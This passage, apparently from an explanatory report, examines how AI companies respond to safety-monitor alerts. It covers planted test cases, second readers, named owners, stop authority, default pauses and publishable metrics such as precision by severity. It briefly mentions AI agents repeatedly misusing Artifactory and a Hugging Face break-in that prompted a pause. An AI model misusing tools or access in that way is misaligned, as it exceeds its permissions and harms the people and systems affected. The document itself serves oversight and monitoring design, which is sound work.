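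AI companies could also adapt the silent alert. They could randomly vary how an alert looks, who receives it, or whether it includes a model's summary, and then compare what people do. They should still show every reviewer the alert itself, because it would be wrong to hide warnings of a planned shooting from half of them.

### Changing how people work

Companies can also leave the alerts alone and change the organisation that receives them. Five such changes come up often, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

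Planting test cases is the change with the best evidence. Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A message then reveals the test, so screeners soon learn what they missed. Planted cases also make targets less rare. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets if they had short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they got feedback.

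Reviewers at the invented chatbot company almost never learn of their mistakes, and planted cases would change that. If the company planted two cases a day in each reviewer's queue, it would need about 17 reviewers on top of its 280. Each reviewer would get 40 planted cases in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to spot someone who misses most of them, but not to rank two decent reviewers, because a person who catches 70% on average could easily catch anywhere from 22 to 34 in a given month.

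The planted conversations would have to be as subtle as real ones, or the scores would be too high. Someone would also have to intercept them before a reviewer reported an invented user to the police. If reviewers become more suspicious of everyone, they will escalate more harmless conversations. With 10,000 false alerts a day, escalating one percentage point more of them would mean investigating 100 more innocent users each day.

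Planted cases test only the step in which they appear. In 2015, undercover government inspectors got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, although screeners had worked for years with images planted in X-rays of bags. At least one inspector had a fake bomb taped to his back, and practice with bag X-rays would not have helped screeners find it.

Medicine offers good evidence for having a second person read closed alerts. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every breast scan, and the second finds some cancers that the first missed. The cost depends on how many alerts the second person has to read. Suppose the chatbot company's reviewers work through the full queue and wrongly close 30% of the 90 real alerts, or 27 a day. Rereading every closed alert would cost about $100,000 a day. If the second readers also missed 30%, they would recover 19 cases at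 about $5,300 each. If a triage model has already cut the queue to 281 alerts, and reviewers miss 20% of the 81 real ones, a second reading costs about $2,200 a day and recovers 13 cases at about $170 each. Both estimates optimistically assume that the two readers make independent mistakes.

A second reader helps only if the first one misjudged the case. In the Tumbler Ridge case, another reader who applied the same standard for police referrals could have reached the same answer.

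The case for giving each alert a named owner is mostly common sense. In Wilson's trial, the typical patient's alert reached seven clinicians, and each could have assumed another was handling it. In SCREEN, a nurse and a physician had to acknowledge each alert, and patients did better. But neither trial tested ownership separately, and the two differed in the disease and the treatment available. At OpenAI, an owner for the May observation might have reported it to the leaders who handled the July incident, or might have recorded it and done nothing more.

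Giving workers the authority to stop production has a long history in manufacturing. At Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. The cord is one part of a larger production system, so its separate effect is hard to measure. For AI, the evidence consists of a few incidents. In the June case that Axios reported, more authority would have helped only if OpenAI's on-call staff had also judged the danger differently.

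Pausing by default, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, has the least evidence behind it, since OpenAI introduced the rule only in August and has published no results, but the reasoning is sound. Experts told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If an unnecessary pause costs $40,000, pausing pays for itself when it has at least a 1% chance of preventing another $4 million investigation, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

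Pressure to loosen the rule will build up, because every false pause disrupts staff's work, while nobody notices a disaster that didn't happen. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* quotes OpenAI describing its first safeguards for the long-running model it suspended before July as "deliberately conservative". The company has since tuned them to interrupt less, which it says has not weakened them. This may be reasonable, but outsiders would need to see the cases the safeguards missed, as well as the interruptions, to judge.

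### What a company could publish

An AI company could share five figures that let outsiders judge how it responds to alerts, without revealing users' conversations or explaining how to evade a monitor.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by severity | Share of alerts at each level of severity that turn out to be real | Reviewers decide what is "real", and they make mistakes |
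| Time to decision | Hours from flag to decision, for the typical alert and the slowest tenth | Careless closures improve it |
| Share of alerts leading to corrective action | Alerts that led to a pause, ban, police referral or repair | Includes action against harmless users |
| Errors in sampled closures | Real violations that fresh reviewers find in a random sample of closed alerts | Both reviewers may share a blind spot |
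| Repeat alerts with the same cause | Alerts with a cause that an earlier alert had already revealed | Falls if nobody investigates causes |

Precision has to be measured separately for each severity level because common, minor violations dominate the average. If 60% of 10,000 spam alerts are real and 1% of 100 weapons alerts are, overall precision is 59%, which is useless for judging the weapons alerts.

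Counting repeat signals would have given managers at OpenAI reason to ask what the earlier responses had failed to fix. All four signals that staff noticed between late May and 19 July involved agents misusing Artifactory, so three were repeats. The second repeat came before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

Time to decision is the easiest of the five to measure and probably the most dangerous to use alone. For example, a company might get 1,000 alerts a month, of which 50 are real. Managers worried about the backlog might tell reviewers to decide on every alert within 30 minutes.

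| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to decision | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Alerts that led to action | 50 | 50 |
| Real cases among them | 40 | 24 |
| Real cases in which the action came too late | 8 | 1 |
| Real cases corrected | 32 | 23 |
| Real cases closed by mistake | 10 | 26 |

Decisions are now 15 times as fast, and only one response instead of eight comes too late. But hurried reviewers recognise fewer of the real cases, so the company corrects 23 instead of 32. It also acts against 26 harmless users instead of 10.

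Most of the company's other figures would not show this. The share of alerts leading to action is 5% in both months. The monitor hasn't changed, so its true precision is still 5%. The time to decision for confirmed cases would look excellent, because it leaves out the 26 cases that reviewers closed.

Sampling the closed alerts would reveal the increase in missed cases. If fresh reviewers reread 300 of the 950 closed alerts each month and recognised every real case, they would expect to find about three before the target and eight after it. A difference of that size in a single month could still be luck, so the company would need to sample for several months before it could be confident that the target had done harm.
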